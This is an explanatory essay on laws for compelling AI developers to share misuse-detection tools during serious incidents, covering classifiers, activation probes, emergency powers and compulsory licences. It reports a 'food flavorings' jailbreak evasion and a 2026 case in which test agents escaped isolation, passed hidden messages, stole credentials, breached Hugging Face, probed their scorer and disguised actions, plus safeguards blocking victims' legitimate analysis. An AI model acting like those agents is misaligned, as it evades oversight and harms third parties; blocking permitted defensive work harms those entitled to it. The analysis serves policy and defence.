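# Compelled sharing of AI safety and misuse-detection tools during serious incidents

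## What misuse-detection tools are and what sharing one involves

Companies that run large AI models try to spot customers who use them for serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or designing weapons. The software, data and procedures they use to do this are misuse-detection tools. Developers generally build their own, keep the details private and voluntarily share some of their findings with one another. Under compelled sharing, a state would issue a sharing order during a serious incident, which is a binding instruction to one developer (the source developer) to let others (the recipients) use its tool. No known law provides specifically for such orders, so their legality depends on whether older powers cover them, chiefly compulsory licences, by which a state permits the use of intellectual property without its owner's consent, and emergency laws on industrial production.

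In a hypothetical case, an AI developer called Arden discovers that a criminal group is using its model to break into hospital networks, and it bans the group's accounts. The group opens new accounts with two other developers, Birch and Cole, and continues the attacks. Neither company can tell the group's requests from the ordinary work of security engineers. Arden has a classifier, which is a model that scores how likely text, images or actions are to belong to a forbidden class. It also has a system that links accounts controlled by the same person or group, and a list of threat indicators, which are facts that identify an attacker or a method, such as account details, network addresses and file signatures. Arden sends the list to Birch and Cole but declines to share the classifier or the account-linking system, because copies might reach the attackers and because both companies are its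 competitors.

There is a real example of most of this. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported that it responded to a cybercrime operation on its service by banning the accounts, building a classifier tailored to that activity, and giving technical indicators to the authorities to help prevent similar abuse elsewhere.

### The kinds of tool

The oldest kind of misuse-detection tool is signature matching. The standard example is PhotoDNA, Microsoft's software for finding images of child sexual abuse. It converts an image into a short digital signature, or hash, and compares it with a database of hashes of illegal images that investigators have already identified. Microsoft says a hash can't be turned back into the picture, so organisations can share the database without spreading the images. AI developers use the technique too. Anthropic runs hash matching alongside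 classifiers on what users upload to its own services, and it reported 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for such material in the second half of 2025. Signature matching finds copies of material that has already been catalogued, so it is of little use against a request an attacker has just written.

To detect new material, a developer needs a classifier that checks prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes one that starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. Anthropic uses these rules to generate synthetic examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, then trains the classifier on them. An earlier version scored prompts and outputs separately, and attackers evaded it by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks harmless when the output is read without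 the prompt. The current version scores each output together with its prompt.

Running a second large model over every conversation is expensive. A cheaper detector, the activation probe, works on the numbers that the monitored model computes internally as it processes text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, set out the arithmetic for Google's Gemini models. At a chosen layer the model produces, for each token (a word or part of a word), a list of d numbers, written x. The simplest probe is another list of d numbers, w. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and averages the result over the n tokens of the prompt:

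score = σ( (1/n) Σ w·x + b )

Here b is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the score exceeds a threshold τ, the system intervenes. The model already computes x as it runs, so the probe requires almost no extra computation. Averaging can hide a few harmful lines in a very long prompt, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short passages. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Anthropic introduced probes specific to cyber misuse with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Carlini, Lucas and colleagues warned that using such probes to block traffic in real time would hinder some legitimate security research.

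The two approaches work well together. In Anthropic's current system, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a classifier that scores the text. We will assume Arden's classifier is built the same way, because the difference between its stages greatly affects what Birch and Cole could do with it.

Account-level monitoring looks for patterns that no single conversation reveals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training material. A typical prompt asked for expert data analysis, which looked suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts by their network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods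 and synchronized timing. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Arden would face the same problem after banning the hospital attackers, and its account-linking system is the tool for finding their replacement accounts.

Developers need to monitor the actions as well as the words of agents, which are AI systems that operate a computer or carry out long tasks. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues have a model summarize individual interactions and then summarize the summaries, so that a reviewer can see a pattern of misuse across many small steps. OpenAI runs a monitor over its own internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK, it examines the agents' tool use and reasoning within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction, assigns a category and a severity, and alerts staff. OpenAI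 uses this monitor to detect misbehaving agents inside the company, but a developer could use the same kind of system to detect criminal customers.

Misuse-detection tools also include the screening of DNA synthesis orders, which happens outside the AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and their staff review the matches and check the customer. Someone who has obtained a harmful design from an AI model may still need such a firm to make it. Shared screening tools already exist. The Common Mechanism is open-source software that a firm can run itself, while SecureDNA checks encrypted sequences against a database on remote servers.

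### The parts of a classifier and the rights in them

"The classifier" in Arden's case has several parts. The first is a written policy, which in Anthropic's system allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesizing the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. The second is the training data, which may be synthetic, though Kramár and colleagues also used real user traffic, with personal details removed, to teach and test their probes on harmless requests. Training on the data produces the third part, the weights, which are the numbers used for scoring.

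Alert thresholds determine how the system responds to a score. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimizing a weighted sum of missed attacks and false alarms, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. Their cascade passes anything below a lower threshold, flags anything above an upper one, and sends the cases in between to a large language model. The right setting depends on a developer's traffic and on how many honest customers it is willing to obstruct. For Anthropic's system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% on production traffic. Integration code connects these components to the live service by capturing the activations, routing the exchange and stopping the answer.

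The last part is people. Anthropic lists policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering among the skills of its safeguards team. It used both automated safeguards and human investigation to find the 832 accounts in its study of accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Staff also have to correct mistakes. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds and overturned about 1,700.

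Four kinds of legal right can cover these parts. A patent gives an inventor control of an invention for a limited period in return for publishing how it works. Copyright protects the expression in a text or program, but not the ideas. The European Union's database right protects a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database; the United States has no equivalent. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it secret. No known court ruling applies these rights to a misuse classifier, so the entries in the table are inferences from the general rules.

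| Part | Patent | Copyright | EU database right | Trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | No | The wording, not the rules | No | While unpublished |
| Training data | No | Individual texts; an original selection of them | Possible for collected data, doubtful for synthetic data | Yes |
| Weights | Only the method that produces or uses them | Unsettled | Doubtful | Yes |
| Alert thresholds | No | No | No | Yes |
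| Integration code | A technical method, in some cases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Staff knowledge | Rarely | Only what they write down | No | Yes, apart from general skill |

Copyright may not cover a model's weights, because it traditionally requires a human author and an optimization procedure sets each number during training. Synthetic data may fall outside the EU's database right. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU's Court of Justice held that this right protects investment in gathering existing material, not in creating it, and a developer that generates its own examples is creating them. Where the data include real conversations, the customers who typed them may own some of the copyright, and Arden could not license their share.

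Trade secrecy is the only right that appears in every row. A compulsory licence that covered only Arden's patents would leave most of the bundle unshared.

### The forms that sharing can take

A sharing order could require anything from a list of facts to full publication. Threat indicators are the least burdensome for the source developer to share. They reveal what Arden knows about the attackers and, to a careful reader, something about how it caught them. The list still needs careful handling because some entries are personal data and some may point to victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used a stolen AI access key for roughly three weeks to attack further organizations, so an indicator built on that key would have identified its rightful owner. Indicators also become outdated. In another of Anthropic's cases, a Russian-linked espionage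 group used AI agents to check whether security products had flagged its malware and, if so, to rebuild it until they no longer did. Developers already share indicators voluntarily, as Arden has, so an order requiring only indicators would add little in its case.

With hosted access, the tool stays on the source developer's servers, and recipients send it material and get back a verdict. PhotoDNA has worked this way for years. According to Microsoft's *PhotoDNA FAQ*, a third party vets each applicant, and approved companies receive access keys and agree to let Microsoft monitor and audit their use. Arden would keep its code and weights and could cut off a careless recipient. But it would have to supply computing capacity and staff time, it could not choose whom it serves, and each verdict would reveal a little about the tool's thresholds.

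The PhotoDNA approach is harder to apply to text. Microsoft's service immediately converts images into hashes and does not store the images, whereas a text classifier needs the words themselves, so Birch would be sending its customers' conversations to a competitor. Arden's probe would also lose its main advantage, which is that it needs little compute. The probe scores the activations of Arden's model, so Arden would have to run Birch's traffic through that model to produce them.

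A licensed copy lets Birch check conversations without sending them outside the company. In 2009, Microsoft began sharing PhotoDNA as software that companies installed themselves, and more than 70 companies and organizations had used the tool by the time the hosted version appeared. When Microsoft launched the hosted version, it acknowledged that the installed one took time, money and expertise to set up and keep current. Licensing a copy also means that Arden loses control over where the copy is kept and who tests it, and that keeping the tool secret depends on Birch's security as well as Arden's. The text-scoring stage might run on Birch's servers with some work, but the probe would not, because each of its numbers corresponds to a position inside Arden's model and has no meaning in another model.

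If Arden shared a copy with know-how, its engineers would also explain to Birch's staff why a threshold sits where it does, which alerts usually turn out to be false, and how to retrain the classifier when the attackers change their methods. Arden would lose its engineers' working hours during an incident when it needs them itself. The knowledge would also no longer be exclusive to Arden, because Birch's staff would still have it after the emergency ended.

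Source code with training data would let a recipient rebuild the tool. For a probe, this is the first form of sharing with much practical value. Birch could run Arden's labelled examples through its own model, record the activations and train a probe for that model, as Kramár and colleagues did with Gemini. The labelled examples alone might be enough. Arden's loss would be lasting, because the data record its experience of real attacks and a competitor could keep using them for other products. A collection of prompts that defeated earlier safeguards would also be dangerous if attackers obtained it.

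Publishing a tool permanently ends its trade secrecy everywhere and gives attackers a copy to practise on. Publishing only the method reveals much less, and developers do it freely. Kramár and colleagues published the equations for their probes, and Anthropic described the design of its two-stage system. Birch and Cole can already read both, but they lack the data, the settings and the experience. An order requiring Arden only to describe its method would give them little that they could not find in the literature.

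This ranking is based on how much each form intrudes on the source developer. Birch's customers might rank the forms differently, preferring a copy on Birch's own servers to a hosted service at Arden.

### Neighbouring duties, and the state of the law

A sharing order gives another company a working tool, while the existing obligations it is easily confused with give information to a government. Some of these obligations cover incidents. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. If Arden filed such a report, officials would learn about the hospitals, but Birch would still have no detector. Other disclosure rules cover what models can do. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) surveyed the rules and promises then in place. They included a US executive order, which President Trump revoked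 in January 2025, that required developers to give the government the results of adversarial tests. They also included the AI Act's requirement to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches "high impact capabilities".

A duty to install safeguards would fall on Birch and Cole. It might lead them to ask Arden for a licence, but it would not oblige Arden to grant one. An order to hand over a frontier model is a far heavier measure than an order to share a detection tool, because the recipient would gain the dangerous capability itself. Model and tool can be hard to separate. One of the classifiers that Kramár and colleagues tested consists of a written detection prompt and a general-purpose Gemini model. A sensible order for a tool of that design would cover the prompt and leave the recipient to pair it with its own model.

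No known statute, bill or detailed proposal provides for the kind of sharing order the Arden case calls for, though an obscure draft may exist. The nearest official text is the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the code's examples of safety mitigations include offering tools for other actors to use against "the systemic risks stemming from the model". Offering tools is therefore one way for a signatory to meet its commitments, and the tools address risks from the signatory's own model. The example does not cover the Arden case, because Arden's model no longer serves the attackers and the danger now comes from Birch's and Cole's models.

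The academic paper *Position* (2025) argues that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also have to publish a small "analog" of it, trained with the same data and objectives, so that outsiders can do safety research. It also addresses common objections about intellectual property and security. However, the proposed requirement would apply whether or not an incident had occurred, and it would cover the public release of models, not detection tools.

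## Which incidents could justify an order, and who decides

The legal test for when a developer must report an incident differs from the test for when a government may declare an emergency, so a reportable incident does not necessarily justify declaring one.

### When a developer must report

Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice gives its signatories specific deadlines for a first report: two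 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other harm. Article 73 sets limits of two to fifteen days for high-risk systems, a separate category that includes some medical and recruitment software.

California and New York use a narrower concept, the critical safety incident. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that rewrote the state's RAISE Act, lists four events that qualify:

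- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

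California's SB 53 covers the same four kinds of incident as New York's RAISE Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft "with no meaningful human oversight". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that both states define catastrophic risk identically.

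California's law, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, according to the copy of the code published by Counsel Stack. New York's law gives them 72 hours from when they have good reason to believe an incident has occurred, but according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), it does not take effect until January 1, 2027. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

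The hospital attacks in Arden's case probably fall outside the California and New York laws. People are directing the model, so its conduct has human oversight, and the attacks might not count as a critical safety incident even with sixty injured patients. The EU definition fits better because it includes indirect harm. Both state laws let officials pass reports to other parts of government but do not provide for passing them to other developers, such as Birch and Cole.

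### When a state may declare an emergency

| Law | Test | Who decides | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Emergencies Act | None; the Act leaves "national emergency" undefined | The President | One year, renewable without limit | Congress can end it by joint resolution, subject to the President's veto |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to UK security | The King in Council, or a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay | 30 days, renewable | Regulations lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them; courts can quash them |
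| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | An "exceptional, unexpected and sudden" event that severely disrupts free movement or essential supply chains | The Council of the EU, on a proposal from the Commission | Six months, renewable | The EU's Court of Justice can annul the Council's decision |

The US National Emergencies Act is the easiest to invoke but does the least by itself. A declaration activates powers in other statutes, and the President must name the ones he intends to use, but the Act itself gives him no power over companies. A US sharing order would therefore need authority from another statute. The main candidate, the Defense Production Act, has its own threshold and does not require a declaration of this kind.

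The British Act comes closest to a general power. Its definition of damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption of health services, and the emergency need only be "about to occur". Ministers can make emergency regulations without a separate declaration, but they must be satisfied that the regulations are necessary, that the need is urgent and that existing law would be too slow or too weak. The regulations must also be proportionate. They may requisition property, but it is unclear whether that includes unwritten know-how. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed separate legislation.

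EU Regulation 2024/2747 has applied since May 2026. Its emergency mode is relevant mainly because the EU's new compulsory licence can be used only when a crisis or emergency mode such as this one has been activated. The regulation protects the movement of goods, services and people across the single market, so an attack that killed hospital patients in three member states without interrupting trade might not qualify as an emergency under it.

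### What a defensible trigger would contain

Four elements of a trigger follow from what a sharing order is for, although the list is a synthesis and no statute combines them.

The harm must be severe, because an order can permanently expose the source developer's secrets. It must also be imminent or ongoing, and enough of it must still be ahead when the tool starts running. The attackers must be using several developers' services, because if they used only the source developer's, it could ban them itself. Finally, the recipients must be failing to detect attacks that the tool would detect, and detection must be able to stop at least some of those attacks.

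Existing law supplies models for severity and imminence. Spread and causation are particular to this problem, and officials would find causation the hardest to establish. A rough estimate of the harm that an order would prevent is

harm prevented = H × s × g × (1 − m)

where H is the harm still to come once the tool is running, s is the share of it that passes through the recipients' models, g is the increase in the proportion of attacks they stop, and m is the share of stopped attacks that the attackers complete by other means. If any of the first three terms is close to zero, so is the benefit, however terrible the incident.

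### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report traces the attack to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran the test with its usual safeguards off, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they began leaving one another messages in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. On July 8 they exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On July 10 one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. On July 11 an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to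 several of the company's computing clusters.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, from the AI evaluation group METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

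Hugging Face found the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used language models to sort its security alerts, and the pattern among them revealed the compromise. The company made the attack public on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI learned of its own role on July 20. The day before, an ordinary security monitor had flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. The two companies compared their findings and saw that the credentials and a storage account matched.

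OpenAI had earlier warnings. On June 27 an alert led its responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. On July 5 responders found that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. They rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or did not act on.

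A sharing order would have done little to prevent the breach. OpenAI already had the most useful tool, a monitor for its internal agents, but had concentrated it on coding work rather than research tests like ExploitGym. OpenAI says the expanded system it now runs would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is its own retrospective estimate, which Wijk and colleagues did not check. If the estimate is right, OpenAI needed to use its own monitor more widely. Hugging Face could not have used that monitor, because it reads the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI could access. It is also unclear what Hugging Face's detector could have added at OpenAI, where staff had seen the alerts and misjudged them.

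Sharing threat indicators faster might have helped a little. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up OpenAI's Artifactory address. If Hugging Face had sent OpenAI that address by July 17, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, OpenAI might have stopped its tests before July 19, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, and a phone call would have been enough to pass on the address.

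Hugging Face reported that its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the material contained real attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. An order requiring providers to let verified victims past their misuse-detection tools would have helped the staff more than an order to share those tools.

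The breach also shows that the reporting definitions can be awkward to apply. Nobody died, so under California law the question is whether the agents deceived their developer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents successfully disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These accounts are hard to reconcile. Even if deception is established, someone must judge whether it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders would not ordinarily learn whether a company had filed one.

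### Arden's case and a slow fraud

Arden's case meets more of the test. The attacks on hospitals are severe and continuing, the attackers have moved to two other developers, and the British Act would probably cover the attacks. The remaining difficulty is causation, because the order might prevent only a few attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that the group would break into 20 more hospitals, five of them before Birch and Cole can install the tool. The group uses Birch's and Cole's models for 80% of the remaining 15 attacks, or 12. The tool raises the proportion the two developers stop from 10% to 60%, so they stop six more attacks. If the attackers complete half of those six with an open-weight model on their own machines, where no developer is watching, the order protects three hospitals.

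Protecting three hospitals may well justify an order. But the answer depends on estimates that officials would have to make during the attack, and even a short delay in installing the tools could greatly reduce the benefit. No government could draft, serve and enforce an order in the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents needed. Sharing orders therefore make the most sense against campaigns that last for weeks or months.

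Emergency law is worst at handling slow campaigns made up of many small harms. Suppose a fraud ring uses several developers' models to impersonate relatives on the telephone. Over a year it steals $3,000 from each of 400,000 people, or $1.2 billion in all. Each call looks like an ordinary conversation, and no single day stands out. The total exceeds the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident, and it would exclude this fraud anyway because people supervise it. The EU's emergency mode requires a sudden event. The British phrase "event or situation" might cover the fraud, though ministers would have to explain why something that had gone on for a year had become urgent. Harms that are hard to value in dollars fit these laws even less well. CalMatters (2025) reports that critics object to SB 53's definition of catastrophic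 risk because it omits AI's ability to spread disinformation.

A legislature could solve part of this by allowing losses caused by the same group over a fixed period to be added together. But investigators may be unable to prove that one ring committed 400,000 thefts without a tool that links the accounts, which is the tool they want to order a developer to share. It would be sensible to first have the source developer run its own tool on a sample of known cases and report what it finds.

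### How much to leave to judgement

The case for a broad trigger is that nobody can list the dangerous events in advance. A statute drafted in early 2026 might easily have left out an attack on another firm by hundreds of a company's own test agents. Narrow definitions also tend to describe harm that has already happened. Three of the four events in the California and New York definitions require a death, an injury or other harm to have occurred. A sharing order with the same threshold would often come too late to prevent harm.

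American experience shows the risk of the opposite choice. Presidents have renewed Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran every year since. In 2019 both houses of Congress voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. A president with similar freedom over sharing orders could use a modest incident to give a favoured company its rival's best tool. Politics would influence these decisions even without bad faith. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) remarked that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

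Expiry dates, the usual protection against overuse, work poorly here because Birch's engineers would keep what they had learned after the order lapsed. Review therefore has to come before disclosure when the order is for source code, training data or know-how. Hosted access is easier to undo, so a minister could reasonably order it before review and defend the decision to a court or parliament within days.

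A statute could define some elements broadly and others narrowly. For example, it could define severity to include accumulated losses and threatened harm, but require firm evidence that the missing tool would make a difference. This would let a government respond to an unforeseen kind of attack, and it would have ruled out an order in the Hugging Face case.

Ministers are poorly placed to judge that evidence, and the companies have reasons to slant it. Arden would probably argue that its tool could not work elsewhere, while Birch and Cole would benefit from saying it could. Independent experts could test these claims, but they need time. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's premises, spread over nearly three weeks, with the company's cooperation and more than a thousand transcripts. They published on August 26, six weeks after the attack ended, and OpenAI had the right to redact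 non-public information. An assessor with a statutory right of entry and a narrower question might be faster, but probably not fast enough unless it had examined the main developers' tools before any emergency.

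## Compulsory licences and what they leave out

If an assessor found that Arden's tool would help Birch and Cole, the government would still need a law allowing it to act. The most established power over someone else's technology is the compulsory licence. Governments have mostly used it for patented medicines, which a generic manufacturer can often copy once it has permission. Permission would help Birch and Cole much less, because most of Arden's tool is secret.

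### The international rule

The TRIPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty on intellectual property, doesn't require countries to have compulsory licences for patents, but Article 31 sets conditions for those that do. The would-be user must first seek a voluntary licence on reasonable commercial terms, and can turn to the state only if those efforts fail within a reasonable time. A government may waive this requirement for public non-commercial use or in "a national emergency or other circumstances of extreme urgency", though in an emergency it must still notify the patent owner as soon as it reasonably can. In the Doha Declaration of 2001, WTO members affirmed that each may decide what counts as an emergency, so a government facing attacks on hospitals would have little trouble justifying the waiver.

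Most of the other conditions apply even in an emergency. The authority must consider each case on its merits and limit the licence to its purpose. The licence can't be exclusive, so the owner may keep using the invention and licensing it to others. The owner must receive adequate remuneration and be able to seek independent review of both the licence and the payment. The authority must be able to end the licence once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to recur.

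The licensed use must be "predominantly for the supply of the domestic market", a condition that suits a factory better than an online service. If 90% of Birch's customers live abroad, a licence to screen all of its traffic might break this rule. Article 31bis makes an exception for exports of medicines, but not for software. Neither the domestic-market rule nor the duty to negotiate applies when a licence corrects an anti-competitive practice.

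A compulsory licence gives the user only permission. Article 29 requires patent applicants to disclose an invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out, so in theory permission is enough. But a patent on a detector need only describe the method, and the owner can withhold the trained weights, most of the data and whatever its engineers learned after filing.

Article 39 requires countries to protect information the owner keeps back as a trade secret, if the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The owner must be able to stop others from acquiring, using or disclosing it without consent "in a manner contrary to honest commercial practices". A footnote gives breach of contract and breach of confidence as examples.

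TRIPS has no equivalent of Article 31 for trade secrets. This could mean that states may not compel firms to share secrets, since the treaty sets out no conditions for doing so. But Article 39 can also be read as aimed at dishonest business conduct, and a firm that receives a secret under a lawful public order has done nothing dishonest. The second reading fits the treaty's wording better. A separate paragraph of Article 39, on test data that companies submit for the approval of medicines and farm chemicals, allows disclosure "where necessary to protect the public". This supports either reading, because the drafters accepted that states sometimes disclose secrets but thought the permission had to be explicit. No known WTO ruling settles the point.

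### The EU's crisis licence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025), in force since January 2026, created a compulsory licence that is valid in every member state at once. National licences stop at the border. Under Article 4, the European Commission may grant the EU licence only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The EU has declared a crisis or emergency mode under one of three laws listed in the regulation's annex.
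2. Supplying "crisis-relevant products" in the EU requires the use of a protected invention.
3. Other means, including voluntary agreements, could not be achieved within a reasonable time and could not ensure access to the products. The regulation calls this a measure of last resort.
4. The right holder has had the opportunity to comment.

The first condition would probably be the hardest to meet in Arden's case. Two of the three listed laws concern public health emergencies and medical supplies. The hospital attacks might not trigger the emergency mode of the third, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act. The list omits the EU's Cyber Solidarity Act, a 2025 law on preparing for and responding to large cyberattacks. The Commission must review the list by the end of 2027 and can propose additions.

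If the Council has activated the internal market emergency mode, the Commission gathers preliminary information on the shortage, who could make the product and the rights that cover it. If a licence looks necessary, the Commission publishes a notice on its website that identifies the product, gives any known details of the rights and their owner, and invites comments. It also asks an advisory body, in this case the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Board, for an opinion. The board hears from the owner and potential licensees and explores whether they could reach a voluntary agreement. The Commission sets the board's deadline according to the urgency of the case and need not follow the board's opinion.

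If the Commission decides to continue, it sends the owner and the potential licensees its proposed terms with a summary of the opinion, and they may comment again. It then needs the approval of a committee of member states. In urgent cases it can put the licence into effect immediately and submit it to the committee afterwards. The licence must specify the patents, the licensee, the duration, the payment and the maximum quantity of products. It expires automatically when the emergency mode ends. The owner can challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice, and the parties can replace it with a voluntary agreement at any time.

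None of these steps has a minimum length, but two rounds of comments and an opinion would probably take weeks. The notice could also help the hospital attackers, a problem that would not arise with a vaccine. The Commission must protect confidential information, but the notice has to identify the product in short supply. The attackers could read on a public website that Europe is short of detectors for their method, and perhaps which company has one.

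### What Birch and Cole would receive

Article 2 limits the licence to patents, utility models, published applications for either, and supplementary protection certificates. A utility model is a lighter kind of patent that some member states offer. A supplementary protection certificate extends protection for a medicine or pesticide after its patent expires, so it is irrelevant to Arden. The regulation leaves EU rules on copyright and databases unchanged and "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets".

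Suppose Arden holds a European patent on its two-stage design. The effects in the table are inferences from the regulation's wording, which no court has yet interpreted.

| Part of Arden's tool | What a licence would permit | What Birch would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Nothing new | The unpublished text |
| Training data | Nothing new | Labelled examples of the attacks |
| Weights | Use of a patented training or scoring method | The trained numbers |
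| Alert thresholds | Use of a patented way of setting them | Arden's settings |
| Integration code | Use of a patented technical method | The code, which copyright still protects |
| Staff knowledge | Nothing new | The engineers' help |

Birch could now build its own two-stage detector without fear of a patent suit in the EU. This would help if Arden's patent were broad and Birch's lawyers had been holding its engineers back, but there is little sign that patents cause such problems. No known patent dispute concerns a misuse-detection tool, and Birch's real difficulty is still its lack of training examples.

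A newly built tool may have no patent to license. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing. If Arden built its classifier this spring in response to a new kind of attack, it would have no granted patent or published application yet. The Commission would have nothing to license, and Birch would face no patent barrier.

The licensee must also be able to exploit the invention quickly, which according to the regulation's preamble means having the facilities, expertise and supply chains. This makes sense for a vaccine, where the Commission wants to find an idle factory that can start work. Birch, however, is short of the expertise it would have to show. It could argue that it has able machine-learning engineers and needs only Arden's data, but the licence would not give it the data either.

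The Commission would have a weak case for filling the gap through Article 13, which forbids both parties acts or omissions that could undermine the licensing process. It could argue that Arden's refusal to explain its classifier is such an omission, but the express rule on trade secrets in Article 2 would mean little if a general duty of good conduct could override it. The regulation also sets no fine for an uncooperative right holder, since its fines of up to €300,000 and its daily penalties apply only to licensees.

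### Software as a crisis-relevant product

It is debatable whether the licence could apply to software. The regulation defines a crisis-relevant product as one that is "indispensable for responding to a crisis or emergency" or for addressing its impact, and doesn't specify whether a product must be physical. The activities it covers include "using" as well as making and selling, and Birch would be using a classifier. Under the preamble, the definition should also be general enough to suit various kinds of crisis.

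The rest of the text supports the opposite reading. A licence exists to ensure the supply of products, but Birch would run the detector on its own servers and supply it to nobody. The preamble describes emergency modes as dealing with shortages of "products and services", but the binding definition mentions only products. A patent on a detection method raises a further difficulty, because the regulation mentions only processes required to manufacture a product. A court that wanted to help in an emergency could probably stretch the words to include a software package that a supplier delivers to several developers, but it would have to stretch them further to include a method that Birch applies internally.

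The licensee's obligations show how firmly the drafters had goods in mind:

- **Quantity.** The licence must set a maximum quantity, and the licensee must record how much it makes or markets. For a classifier, the Commission could count installations, messages screened or days of use. A cap on messages would be perverse during an attack.
- **Labelling.** The product must carry a mark showing that it was made under a compulsory licence, and should differ from the owner's version in its packaging, colour or shape where feasible. A notice in the code could serve as the mark. Before marketing, which by definition includes use, the licensee must also publish the product's distinguishing features and the quantities for each member state. Attackers would find that page useful.
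- **Export.** The licensee may not export the product, and the licence has no force outside the EU. Copying the classifier to a data centre in Virginia would look like an export, but customs officers don't inspect downloads. It is less clear whether Birch exports anything when a server in Dublin screens a conversation from a customer in Brazil.

The Commission could soften some of this when it writes the detailed labelling rules, but it can't waive the export ban or the requirement to set a maximum quantity. So even if software qualifies, a licence would permit less than Birch needs and impose obligations that don't suit its business.

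### The American powers

American law has no general emergency licence like the EU's, but it has an older power that is simpler and in some respects wider. Section 1498 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, *Patent and copyright cases*, lets the federal government use any patented invention without asking the owner, negotiating first or declaring an emergency. The owner can't stop the use and can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". TRIPS expressly allows countries to limit owners to payment in this way.

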